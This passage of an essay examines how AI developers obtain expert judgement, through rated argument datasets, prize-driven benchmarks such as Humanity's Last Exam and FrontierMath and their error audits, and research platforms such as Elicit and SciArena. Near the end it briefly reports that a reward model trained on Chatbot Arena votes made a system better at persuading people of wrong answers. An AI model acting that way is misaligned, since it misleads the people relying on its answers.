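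Persuasion is only one explanation for the rise in agreement among strongly confident judgements. Raters may instead have learned from discussion which of their judgements deserved confidence. That would fit with agreement falling among weak and medium judgements and not rising overall.

The agreement rate cannot show whether a lone expert persuaded anyone. Each researcher talked to only one other person, so nobody had to win over a majority. Suppose one researcher spots the problem with the transcripts and convinces her partner, while the other pair misses it. The two pairs now disagree more than before, even though the discussion worked.

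Baig and colleagues recorded scores before and after each discussion, and other AI safety researchers can request the data. They could find proposals where one rater's first score differed sharply from the other three, then count how often she and her partner each moved towards the other's score. The transcripts would show whether raters moved because of a reason or out of politeness. This would measure persuasion, but establishing that the persuasive rater was right would take other evidence.

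### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts may find it easier to agree on whether an argument works than on who is right. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good, can still agree that a particular objection to it is strong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of short texts and critiques of them, built on this principle.

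The paper's collection has 951 rated critiques of texts on subjects including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality is how badly the original text would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
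- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means.
- Dead weight is the proportion that adds nothing to the argument.
- Single issue is how far it sticks to one point.
- The overall score is the rater's judgement of the critique as a whole.

The product of centrality and strength estimates how much of the original argument the critique refutes. Suppose an argument gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough. The conclusion is then 75% likely. Completely refuting one reason cuts that to 50%, a third less, so the critique scores about 0.33 for centrality, 1 for strength and 0.33 for the product.

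One text in the collection claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

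The two critiques open with the same sentence and sound equally confident, but all three raters gave them very different scores. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored the bad one 0.9.

Four of the paper's five authors and two colleagues, Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden, supplied all the ratings. The paper describes no outside recruitment. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques. A short text and critique take 5 to 15 minutes on average, so her ratings would have taken roughly 80 to 240 hours, plus extra time for the longer texts. She was doing her own research, so her willingness to do this is weak evidence of how a philosopher would respond to a vendor.

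To test agreement, the raters scored 52 of the critiques without seeing one another's ratings. Four rated all 52, and the other two rated some. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing the results in two meetings. Cooper and colleagues told them not to change a score merely because others disagreed, which sensibly protects a lone dissenter.

Before discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127, on a measure that combines the seven dimensions. Afterwards, the gap was between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, the best model tested, had a gap of 0.169. This comparison favours the human raters, because their own final scores are part of the average. A fairer one uses 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

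After the meetings, only three large disagreements remained. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence for the principle behind the collection. The results suggest that rating arguments removes much, but not all, of the disagreement on conceptual questions.

In one of the three remaining disagreements, a single rater differed from three others. The original text's argument is that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only other people's interference can. The critique's objection is that it is counterintuitive to call a person whose government removed their legs at birth less free than a person born without legs. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The fourth, Cooper, who rated nearly everything else in the collection, gave it 0.35.

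She may have seen a weakness that the others missed, or she may not share their intuition. The collection keeps every rating, so a later researcher can examine the disagreement. But most critiques outside the test set have only one or two ratings, usually including hers, and there may be similar undiscovered disagreements among them. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing different raters might have changed the results.

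### Checks that don't depend on agreement

The collection has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and Cooper has rated all but 16 of the critiques. The collection supplies 60% of the score in an index that her team built with Anthropic to measure how well models handle conceptual questions (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026)). A model's score on the collection is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Cooper's team estimates that even excellent ratings would score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy. Since so many of the ratings are Cooper's, the score mostly measures agreement with her. Any bias of hers could also pass into a model trained on the ratings, such as the one described in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*.

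The other 40% of the index comes from two tests that don't score models on matching anyone's opinion. One checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If it gives a 20% chance that an AI will deceive its developers and a 30% chance that the AI will deceive them and escape, it has made a mistake, whatever happens in future. A vendor could use the same test to catch some careless human raters, but it wouldn't identify the best ones, because a person can be consistent and still wrong.

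The second test has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, each with an answer that a second expert has checked. Epoch AI notes that the scoring excludes questions about attitudes that have no objectively correct answer. Fable 5 gets 98% of the scored questions right, while the best models remain well below the estimated ceiling on the rated arguments. In this field, expert judgement can therefore add the most on the questions where developers find that judgement hardest to check.

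For research proposals, a developer could also carry out the projects. *rTaste* notes that people's judgements of ideas can change once someone has tried them. A fellowship that already funds four-month projects could take ten pairs of proposals on which its raters strongly disagreed and fund both projects in each pair. Judges who did not know the earlier scores could then compare the results. They might disagree about which project taught them more, but they would know whether the experiments had worked.

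## Offering authorship, prizes and public standing

Emery Cooper's ratings went into a research paper with her name on it, which is more credit than a vendor's raters usually get. Authorship raises b, the value an expert gets from an hour's work besides her pay, and a prize or good publicity can do the same. In the largest schemes of this kind, experts have written questions for tests of AI rather than rated a model's answers.

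### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI wanted a test of academic knowledge that leading models would fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered co-authorship to anyone who got a question into the test, and listed contributors in order of how many questions they got in. The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they judged best and $500 for each of the next 500.

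*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the organisers and contributors published in *Nature*, reports contributions from nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, and some were top experts. For example, Richard Stanley wrote the standard textbook on enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, and Ciprian Manolescu settled a decades-old question about high-dimensional spaces. Many others describe themselves as independent researchers, and one gives a New York school as an affiliation.

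The prizes alone can't explain why professors took part. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that would beat the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. The prize money averages $38 per successful question, or about $13 an hour if each took three hours to write. A leading mathematician had better odds than most and may have hoped for a $5,000 prize, but authorship and the fun of beating a machine probably mattered more to her.

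Authorship works well as a reward for a single question but poorly for months of work. Suppose a biologist values having her name on the paper at $1,000. If her question takes four hours, she effectively earns $250 an hour. A second question would only move her up a list of nearly 1,000 names, which is worth much less to her. If the organisers had asked for 200 hours of rating in return for the same authorship, she would have earned $5 an hour.

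Each question needed one short answer that a program could check. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went on to review only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements to the remaining questions, and in a second round organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

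The organisers did not expect reviewers to check each solution in full. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Someone with a doctorate in biology who had never dissected a hummingbird could quickly confirm that the question is clear and has a definite answer, but not that the contributor's number is right.

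### How a search for hard questions collects wrong ones

A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the contributor's answer is wrong. In the second case, even a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail therefore removes most of the questions with correct answers and hardly any of those with wrong ones.

Let e be the share of questions that start with a wrong official answer, and f the share of sound questions that beat the models. If no model ever happens to give the same wrong answer as the contributor, the share of faulty questions among those that beat the models is

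e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

Nobody knows what e was for Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose it was only 5%. Then 3,500 of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers, and all 3,500 would be among the 13,000 that beat the models, making up 27% of them. (This is rough, because some of the attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question.)

The problem gets worse as models improve. If e stayed at 5% and the best models failed on only 5% of sound questions, faulty questions would make up 51% of those that appeared to stump the models and went on to reviewers. If the models failed on only 1% of sound questions, that share would rise to 84%.

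All of this can happen without anyone cheating. If a biologist misremembers a detail, she will find that every model's answer differs from hers. Because she was trying to write a question that models get wrong, she may well take this as success, and a prize gives her another reason not to recheck her answer.

### The audits

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Its software searched the scientific literature, and independent specialists also checked questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that the models had to get each question wrong. FutureHouse also released a smaller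 set of questions it had vetted.

Before release, the organisers had recruited students from top American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full. After the first round, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to fail a question. The higher figure is close to FutureHouse's.

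In the *Nature* paper, the organisers argue that the lower figure is fairer because a single reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They also say some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which reviewers would struggle to confirm in the literature.

These are reasonable points, and the woman who ran the kidney trial could have the same trouble with an auditor. But even 18% is nearly one question in five, and an answer that only its author can confirm is a bad basis for a test, especially when anyone could submit one.

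The most thorough audit comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 exam questions, keeping 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. They also revised unclear wording and set aside questions beyond their expertise, so the 73% of questions they revised or left unresolved were not necessarily all wrong.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. The researchers used models' answers to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Alibaba also develops models that compete on the exam.

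After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty (rewards for reporting errors) and audited questions that a model could answer with a web search. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* lists 3,000 questions in the first public version, compared with 2,500 in the *Nature* paper. The organisers also promised a continually updated version called HLE-Rolling.

Finding the errors before release would have been better, but expensive. Having a specialist spend three hours checking each of 2,500 questions, at $150 an hour, would have cost about $1.1 million, more than twice the prize pool. The organisers spent their prize money on getting people to write questions, and finding people able to check them was at least as hard.

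### FrontierMath's mathematicians

Epoch AI recruited more selectively for FrontierMath, a test made of unpublished mathematics problems. It invited and paid its contributors, who numbered more than 70 according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). By one informal account, the fee was roughly $300 to $1,000.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote some of the problems, describes what Epoch wanted. Each problem had to be one that a professional would work on, or give to a collaborator or an exceptionally gifted student. The answer also had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. Nobody is likely to guess a number that long, and a program can check it instantly, so Epoch could collect hundreds of problems without anyone marking proofs.

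The program only compares a model's number with the one the mathematician supplied, so if she made a mistake in a calculation that took her two days, it will mark the right answer wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%.

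Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Errors were about as common among the hardest 50 problems (38%) as among the other 300 (43%). If all 147 faulty problems had wrong official answers, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the original test.

This is a higher rate than FutureHouse found in Humanity's Last Exam, although the contributors were invited specialists and, according to Epoch, expert mathematicians both wrote and vetted the problems. So faulty questions can arise even without a prize for beating models. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and some take days. A reviewer unwilling to spend that long has to trust the author's calculation. Developers therefore need a second expert to check each answer, even if the first expert is excellent.

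### Who the mathematicians were working for

The public did not learn that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI advertised that o3 had scored 25.2% on the test, against a previous best of 2.0%. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians who was paying.

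According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, which draws on the post, the contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. *Thinking Machines* reports that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had made mistakes.

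None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the contributors had no way to check, and a verbal promise gives little protection when a company owns the work outright. The secrecy also affected the deal they had accepted. A mathematician might write a problem for $50 an hour because she thinks the world needs an independent measure of AI, but want $200 for the same problem, or refuse, if she knew a developer would own it. Her other benefits (b) depended on an incomplete understanding of the client.

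The dispute doesn't seem to have permanently discouraged mathematicians from contributing. A newer collection in the series has 50 open problems from working mathematicians, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Open problems have no official answers that could be wrong, so each one comes with its own program to recognise a correct solution. These programs can still contain errors. Two problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Between 10% and 40% of the problems may also have no solution.

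### Problems that mathematicians already had

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set their own test for AI systems. *First Proof* (2026) contained ten questions that had come up in their research, together with encrypted answers. The group included Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, which many mathematicians regard as their highest honour, and Daniel Spielman, a leading theorist of algorithms. They set no rules, gave people a week to try AI systems on the questions before releasing their proofs, and did not grade the attempts.

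This first round was an informal experiment that the mathematicians ran themselves, apparently without pay. A second batch of ten problems followed between March and June, with grading and a foundation in charge, so money may have played a larger part. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the project's aim as giving mathematicians and the public accurate information about what AI can do in research. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls the project an independent assessment. People who care about that aim need much less persuading than people who are helping a company sell a model, and a small fee might even have made helping feel like a job instead of a favour.

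The work also took the contributors little extra time. A FrontierMath author had to invent a problem, solve it and arrange for the answer to be a long number, but the First Proof mathematicians had already proved their results for their own purposes. They only had to write up the question and keep the proof to themselves for a while. Their opportunity cost (c) was small because most of the hours had already gone into research they wanted to do anyway.

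Their incentives were better too. First Proof offered no prize for problems that models couldn't solve, so a problem that models could solve was just as useful. A mathematician who plans to publish a proof under her own name also has a strong reason to get it right. I expect fewer errors for both reasons, though twenty problems are too few to measure the difference.

Twenty problems are also too few to train a model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* explains that First Proof stays small because people have to check the proofs, which takes a lot of time. FrontierMath avoided this work by asking for a number instead of a proof, but later had to correct or remove 147 problems.

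### Experts with famous names

Vendors often forbid experts to discuss their work. Forum AI, by contrast, advertises its experts' names. Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who later ran Facebook's news division, co-founded the company to evaluate how AI systems handle subjects such as politics and health. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI*, the company started with $3 million in funding and a list of experts that included the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Fareed Zakaria, the economist Larry Summers and Kevin McCarthy, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

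Customers are more likely to notice a test with Ferguson's name on it, and he gets a say in how AI systems explain history and foreign policy to millions of people. Forum AI describes its experts as "world-leading". By December 2025 it had tests for politics, geopolitics, health and personal finance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (2025).

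Fame is an unreliable guide to expertise, however. Summers is a leading economist, but McCarthy's standing in foreign affairs comes from holding office rather than studying the subject. That may not matter if the aim is a test that both Republicans and Democrats will accept. The experts would then be acting partly as what Coyne calls an authority, and their mix of political views would matter more than whether each is the best judge. For questions of fact, Forum AI would do better to hire the people other specialists consult, even if they are little known outside the field.

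It is also hard to tell how much work the famous people do. They design the tests, according to Developments Today's *Campbell Brown wants AI's information layer judged by experts, not engagement metrics*, and Forum AI then trains AI judges to score models' answers. Designing a test could mean weeks of argument about what a good answer on Taiwan must contain, or an hour approving someone else's draft. Pota's suspicion that developers use experts mainly to make their choices look legitimate is more plausible when the experts' names are part of the advertising. Forum AI could address that suspicion by publishing how many answers each expert graded and how often the AI judges agreed with them.

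### From test questions to training data

Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters, offered similar rewards for training data. Its *Humanity's Finest* invited "the utmost experts in their respective fields" to write problems beyond doctoral level that leading models could not solve. It offered up to $540 for each problem and solution, and a chance to co-author a paper on how much the data improved models' reasoning. Contributors would also join an exclusive community of researchers and review one another's problems. Outlier would make the results available to AI labs.

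This advertisement shows what Outlier thought would attract such people, but not whether they came. A problem that took ten hours would earn at most $54 an hour, well below Mercor's average, so the offer depends heavily on the paper and the company of other experts. Problems must also be ones the models get wrong, the same rule that fills a collection with mistakes. Review by other specialists would help if they had time to solve the problems and some reward for rejecting bad ones. Any mistakes they missed would go into a model's training.

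Even the successful schemes got only a little work from each person. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), another test of research-level mathematics, has 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). The other tests followed a similar pattern:

| Test | Contributors | Questions | Questions per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 | 2,500 | About 2.5 |
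| FrontierMath, before corrections | More than 70 | 350 | At most 5 |
| *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | 49 | 100 | About 2 |
| First Proof, first batch | 11 | 10 | About 1 |

InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, by comparison, ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 825 each. At 2.5 prompts per person, the same job would have needed more than 13,000 experts. Ranking answers to so few prompts is a weak claim to authorship, so the experts would have needed another reason to take part.

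Rating also gives experts less choice than writing test questions does. The contributors to these tests chose subjects they knew well and questions that interested them, and mostly wrote questions with a definite answer. A rater has to judge the model's answers to whatever the user asked. A professor who enjoyed writing one hard question about hummingbirds might have no interest in comparing two long answers about whether a patient needs a biopsy.

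First Proof's second batch comes closest to that kind of work because people had to grade the models' proofs, which they did for ten problems over a few months. A lab training a model on such grades would need thousands of them, and would need them when the model was ready, even if the mathematicians were busy.

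## Platforms that research communities use for their own work

An expert who has no time to grade answers for a lab may still ask an AI system about her own research, read the reply closely and notice its mistakes. Usually nobody records what she noticed. A research-community platform is a tool or site that researchers use for their own purposes and that records their judgements of model output. Such platforms are meant to collect some of the same judgement from people who would refuse a labelling job.

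Experts on these platforms may give feedback as a by-product of their work. When a kidney specialist searches for trials and keeps two papers out of ten, her choice shows which results were useful. Experts may also give feedback to help their own community. The same specialist might correct a summary of her trial because her colleagues will read it.

Rating answers on a platform she uses for her own work costs an expert less than paid rating. Suppose her opportunity cost (c) is $400 an hour, and she spends 15 minutes reading two answers to a question she wanted answered anyway. Choosing the better one takes another minute, so the rating costs her less than $7. If a vendor sent her the same two answers, she would have no other use for them, so all 16 minutes would count, and the rating would cost her about $107. On the platform, she also avoids the automated interview and the monitoring software.

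This differs from volunteering, because a volunteer does work she would not otherwise do, so she still gives up the full value of whatever else she could have done with that time. It also differs from public voting on sites such as Chatbot Arena. People may use those sites for their own purposes too, but a lay person's vote on a kidney question counts as much as a kidney doctor's.

### A Stack Overflow for small questions

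An early proposal of this kind grew out of experiments at Ought, a non-profit research lab studying factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into parts small enough that people can answer each one without seeing the whole. At the end of 2018, the lab reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments (Ought, 2018). A forum user suggested that it would learn faster from a site like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and called the proposed site Fact Overflow.

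The aim was to answer one large question, with all its parts, within three hours at any time of day. The proposer estimated that this would take 600 to 36,000 users. The site would need so many partly because anyone who had worked on one part might have picked up clues about the others. Two to five people would need 5 to 15 months to build the site, and attracting the users would take 1 to 22 months if the site grew half as fast as Stack Overflow had. The proposer called these estimates sloppy and probably overconfident.

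The proposer also admitted that the site would have to be useful and fun enough to keep people, which looks like the hardest part. Programmers visit Stack Overflow because their code is broken, but few people need to answer an out-of-context fragment of a stranger's question, so Fact Overflow would have depended on volunteers.

A commenter doubted that splitting questions into fragments would much reduce the expertise needed. Their example was the question of what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two classes of particle, is spontaneously broken. The commenter argued that just understanding this question takes at least six years of training in mathematics and physics, and that although the fragments might be easy, only an expert could write them.

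Ought replied that it would eventually need larger experiments, but that scaling up earlier would have been a mistake. Its experiments were changing from week to week, and it is easy to create busywork that reveals nothing about the question being studied. It planned to hire contractors next instead of relying on volunteers, and thought it might build a platform like this later. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments.

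### Elicit and its contractors

Ought then built Elicit, an AI research assistant that researchers had their own reasons to use. It began with literature reviews. According to Ought's *The Plan for Elicit* (2022), about 30% of the researchers who had signed up before this feature existed said they most needed help with literature review. Systematic reviews also follow explicit steps, which a program can copy.

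The lab studied how experts work and divided the job into about ten subtasks, such as finding papers, summarising abstracts, picking out randomised trials and looking for criticism of a method. It wanted to train models on steps that a person would endorse, not only on the final answer. Ought gave forum readers the example of deciding whether a study was double-blind. The tool would check whether the participants and researchers knew who was receiving the treatment, then whether there was a placebo and, at the lowest level, whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A researcher who distrusts the answer could point to the step that went wrong, which would be more useful than rejecting the whole answer.

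Some feedback came from ordinary use. An OECD chapter on Elicit describes how a user selects relevant papers and Elicit then searches their references and the later papers that cite them. The user selects papers to improve her own results, so her judgement of their relevance is a by-product of her search. Users could also click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they saw a wrong answer.

The most informative criticism came in conversation. One forum reader searched familiar subjects and found that Elicit missed studies it should have found. Another, commenting on *The plan for Elicit*, said that Elicit did not cover the forums where AI alignment researchers publish much of their work. Ought could not have learned either of these things from a thumbs-down. Its chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, said the lab still had to learn how to turn a researcher's feedback into better results,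 both for that researcher and across the whole product.

In April 2022 about 1,500 people used Elicit, and 60% of them had used it in an earlier month. In a survey that February, 45% of respondents said they would be very disappointed if it disappeared. These figures are good evidence that researchers wanted the tool, but their interest did not guarantee much data. Only about 150 people used Elicit on more than five days a month. If each had rated one answer on six days, Ought would have received 900 ratings a month, or about 90 for each subtask. Ought also could not have chosen which answers they rated.

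Ought therefore kept using contractors to provide training examples for each new task and evaluate the results. A feature that doesn't exist yet has no users to correct it, and releasing a bad one could drive users away. Even after Ought trained its model on better examples, about 10% of the model's summaries misrepresented the paper, a rate the lab called unacceptable in the comments on *The plan for Elicit*.

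Ought was especially interested in tasks that users could judge and contractors could not, because it saw them as practice for future tasks that neither group could judge. Elicit's *Trust at scale* later reported that sending evaluation tasks to dozens of contractors through Surge AI was cheaper and faster than using experts but "came at a steep cost in trust", partly because contractors generally lacked specialised knowledge. The post also describes experts as expensive and difficult to find.

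Elicit had researchers among its users but still lacked a ready supply of expert judgement, which is a problem for the proposal. People who like a tool enough to use it every week may not want to evaluate it.

### SciArena

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, ran SciArena with university researchers. The site had voting built in and was used to compare how well models answer questions about scientific literature.

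In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a researcher typed a question into a site, which searched a database of more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full papers. The site passed the 30 best matches to two randomly selected models, which each wrote an answer with citations. Another model removed bold type and other decoration so that formatting would not influence the votes. The researcher then picked the better answer, called a tie or rejected both, and could add a comment. She saw the models' names only after voting.

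The first voters were 102 researchers in engineering, natural science, healthcare, and the humanities and social sciences. The paper lists them all as PhD or graduate students. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour's training. They cast 13,204 votes in about four months, or roughly one a day each. Some may have been asking questions they needed to answer anyway, but the group was closer to a selected panel than to people who came to the site because it was useful.

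A second researcher from a similar background judged 100 questions in each field. The original voters also judged some of their own questions again at least two weeks later.

| Field | Agreement with a second researcher | Agreement with own earlier vote |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 94% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 96% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% |
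| Average | 82% | 94% |

The average kappa between researchers was 0.76, much higher than in TASTE, where researchers comparing proposals hardly agreed at all. This is probably because it is easier to judge which answer uses the literature better than to predict which experiment will be more informative. Voters in the humanities and social sciences were the most consistent in their own votes but agreed with each other least. They may have held stable but different views of what makes a good answer, though with only 100 questions in each field, the pattern could also be due to chance.

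As in TASTE, agreement among researchers does not establish accuracy, but it gives a standard for judging how well models predict their votes. The team took 2,000 votes with a clear winner and asked models to pick the answer that the researcher had preferred. Even the best model, OpenAI's o3, was right only 65.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Researchers agreed with one another far more often, so their votes probably contained shared information that o3 missed. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

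Researchers also voted differently from the general public. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used a model to check whether each citation supported the text around it. Among researchers, supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning, and irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered it by about as much. On Search Arena, a public site for comparing models that search the web, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. This is the best evidence that a community of researchers, even one made up of students, can judge answers better than an open crowd.

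### Few votes from the public

Ai2 (2025) later let anyone use SciArena and vote. Four researchers who had tested it for an hour rated how likely they were to keep using it at 7 to 9 out of 10. But Ai2's post *SciArena* (2025), updated in July 2026, reports that 1,693 users had cast only 3,919 votes, about 2.3 each.

The published vote totals do not match. The team's paper reports 20,832 votes by January 2026, and *SciArena*, its NeurIPS conference version, reports more than 19,000. Ai2's lower figure of 3,919 may cover only the public site, but adding the first panel's 13,204 votes brings the total to only 17,123. Neither source explains the difference. If Ai2's figure does cover only public use, most of the votes came from people the team had recruited.

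Part of the trouble may be that the design that made SciArena a good experiment also made it a less useful tool. A researcher who wants an answer would like the best model, but SciArena showed answers from two models chosen at random, which also meant more to read. It also left out systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which search and reason in many steps. Two of the four testers said such systems were too long-winded for simple questions, but people with hard questions had a reason to use them instead of SciArena. Ought had noticed a similar tension in Elicit, where the lab did not always learn anything new from the features that were most useful to researchers.

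Ai2 retired the interactive site on 15 July 2026 but kept the paper, code and data online. Its announcement gives no reason for the closure. It also doesn't break down the 1,693 users by seniority, so some may have been leading scientists. With two or three votes each, they could not have supplied much training data.

### Programmers and mathematicians

Programming suits the idea better, because programmers soon find out whether their code works. In July 2026, Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, announced a version of Code Arena that lets people build and deploy complete applications with databases and user accounts. People who deploy an application may discover faults they would have missed when comparing two pieces of code side by side. But the announcement is aimed at entrepreneurs as well as developers, and users can like a working application without noticing that its passwords are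 insecure. Code Arena is therefore closer to open public voting than to a platform for leading programmers.

First Proof is the closest example of such a platform among mathematicians. It shows that top experts will join a project that belongs to their community, at least briefly, but it was an occasional test rather than a tool they used every week.

### A vote is quicker than a verdict

A researcher can pick a preferred answer within a minute, but the students in *DeepFact* sometimes needed hours to check a difficult claim. The comments from SciArena's voters fit this worry. Citation quality came up in 23.4% of them, completeness and depth in 19.1%, and factual accuracy in only 5.0%. The answers may have contained few errors, or voters may rarely have looked for them. Checking that a citation exists and is on topic is much quicker than checking that the paper's result is right.

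In SciArena's final ranking, o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, finished ahead of the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Users found its answers more detailed and more to the point. It may have been better at this task, or voters may have rewarded the appearance of thoroughness. Longer answers had an advantage there, though a smaller one than on Chatbot Arena. Arena has responded to the general problem by adding a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account.

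One remedy is for the platform to ask researchers whether an answer held up after they have relied on it for, say, a week and read the papers behind it. They would know more by then, though fewer would reply. Another is to use quick votes only to find questions that deserve a careful verdict. The difference between quick votes and careful verdicts matters a lot for training. Wen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to train one of their reward models, and the resulting system became better at persuading people of wrong answers.

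### The people who come and the questions they bring

Feedback on a platform comes from people who chose to use a tool rather than people who chose paid work, so the group is still self-selected. At least 8% of Elicit's users in 2022 had ties to the rationality or effective altruism movements, which are small but heavily involved in AI safety. Everyone on SciArena's first panel had already used AI literature tools. Researchers who distrust such tools stay away, and they may be the most likely to notice the tools' mistakes.

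Top experts have another reason to stay away from these platforms. Someone who has read every trial on a rare kidney disease doesn't need help finding them. She is more likely to ask about a neighbouring subject, such as the genetics of the immune system, where her judgement may be no better than a student's. The platform would then record her opinions mainly on subjects outside her expertise.

SciArena's questions show how this could happen. About 33% asked for an explanation of a concept, 25% asked about the state of a field, and 23% asked about a field's challenges and limitations. Only 9% were about methods. People mostly ask about what they don't know, so they often can't judge the answer well.

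A researcher who rates answers to her own question has an advantage over any hired rater because she knows what she meant. One SciArena user asked about the difference between LCOE and LCOA. LCOE is the levelised cost of electricity, the average cost of each unit over a power station's life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer treated LCOA as the levelised cost of ammonia and cited papers that used the term. The SciArena team counted this as an error because, in context, LCOA meant the levelised cost of abatement, or avoiding carbon emissions. A hired rater could easily have marked the answer correct.

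Platforms can correct for some of this. They can verify users' identities and link votes to publication records, so a developer can separate a specialist's votes on her own subject from her other votes. They can also invite users to test the tool on questions they could answer themselves, as the reader who spotted Elicit's missing studies did. They can send one researcher's question to another who knows the subject better, though answering is a favour and takes more than a spare minute.

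Open platforms also need protection from people who vote carelessly or try to promote a particular model. SciArena compared each user's votes with earlier votes and excluded people whose pattern was unusual enough. Such a check works best on people who vote often. Verifying voters' identities would be safer, because with enough votes the check could also flag an expert who had good reasons to keep disagreeing with everyone else.

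### Who owns the judgement

A user may be happy to improve a tool for her colleagues but object if an AI company trains a product on her corrections without paying her. SciArena counted votes only from people who had accepted its terms, which included data collection. Those people consented, but users often accept terms without reading them, and consent to the use of their votes for ranking models does not obviously cover training.

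Open data is a partial answer. Arman Cohan, a Yale professor and Ai2 researcher who worked on SciArena, told Ai2 that the project aimed to make all its data and code available for others to build on. That stops any single company from keeping the community's work to itself. But unless the licence forbids it, every company can use the data for free, which some contributors would dislike. A ban on commercial training might satisfy them, but would be hard to enforce and would remove much of the benefit to models.

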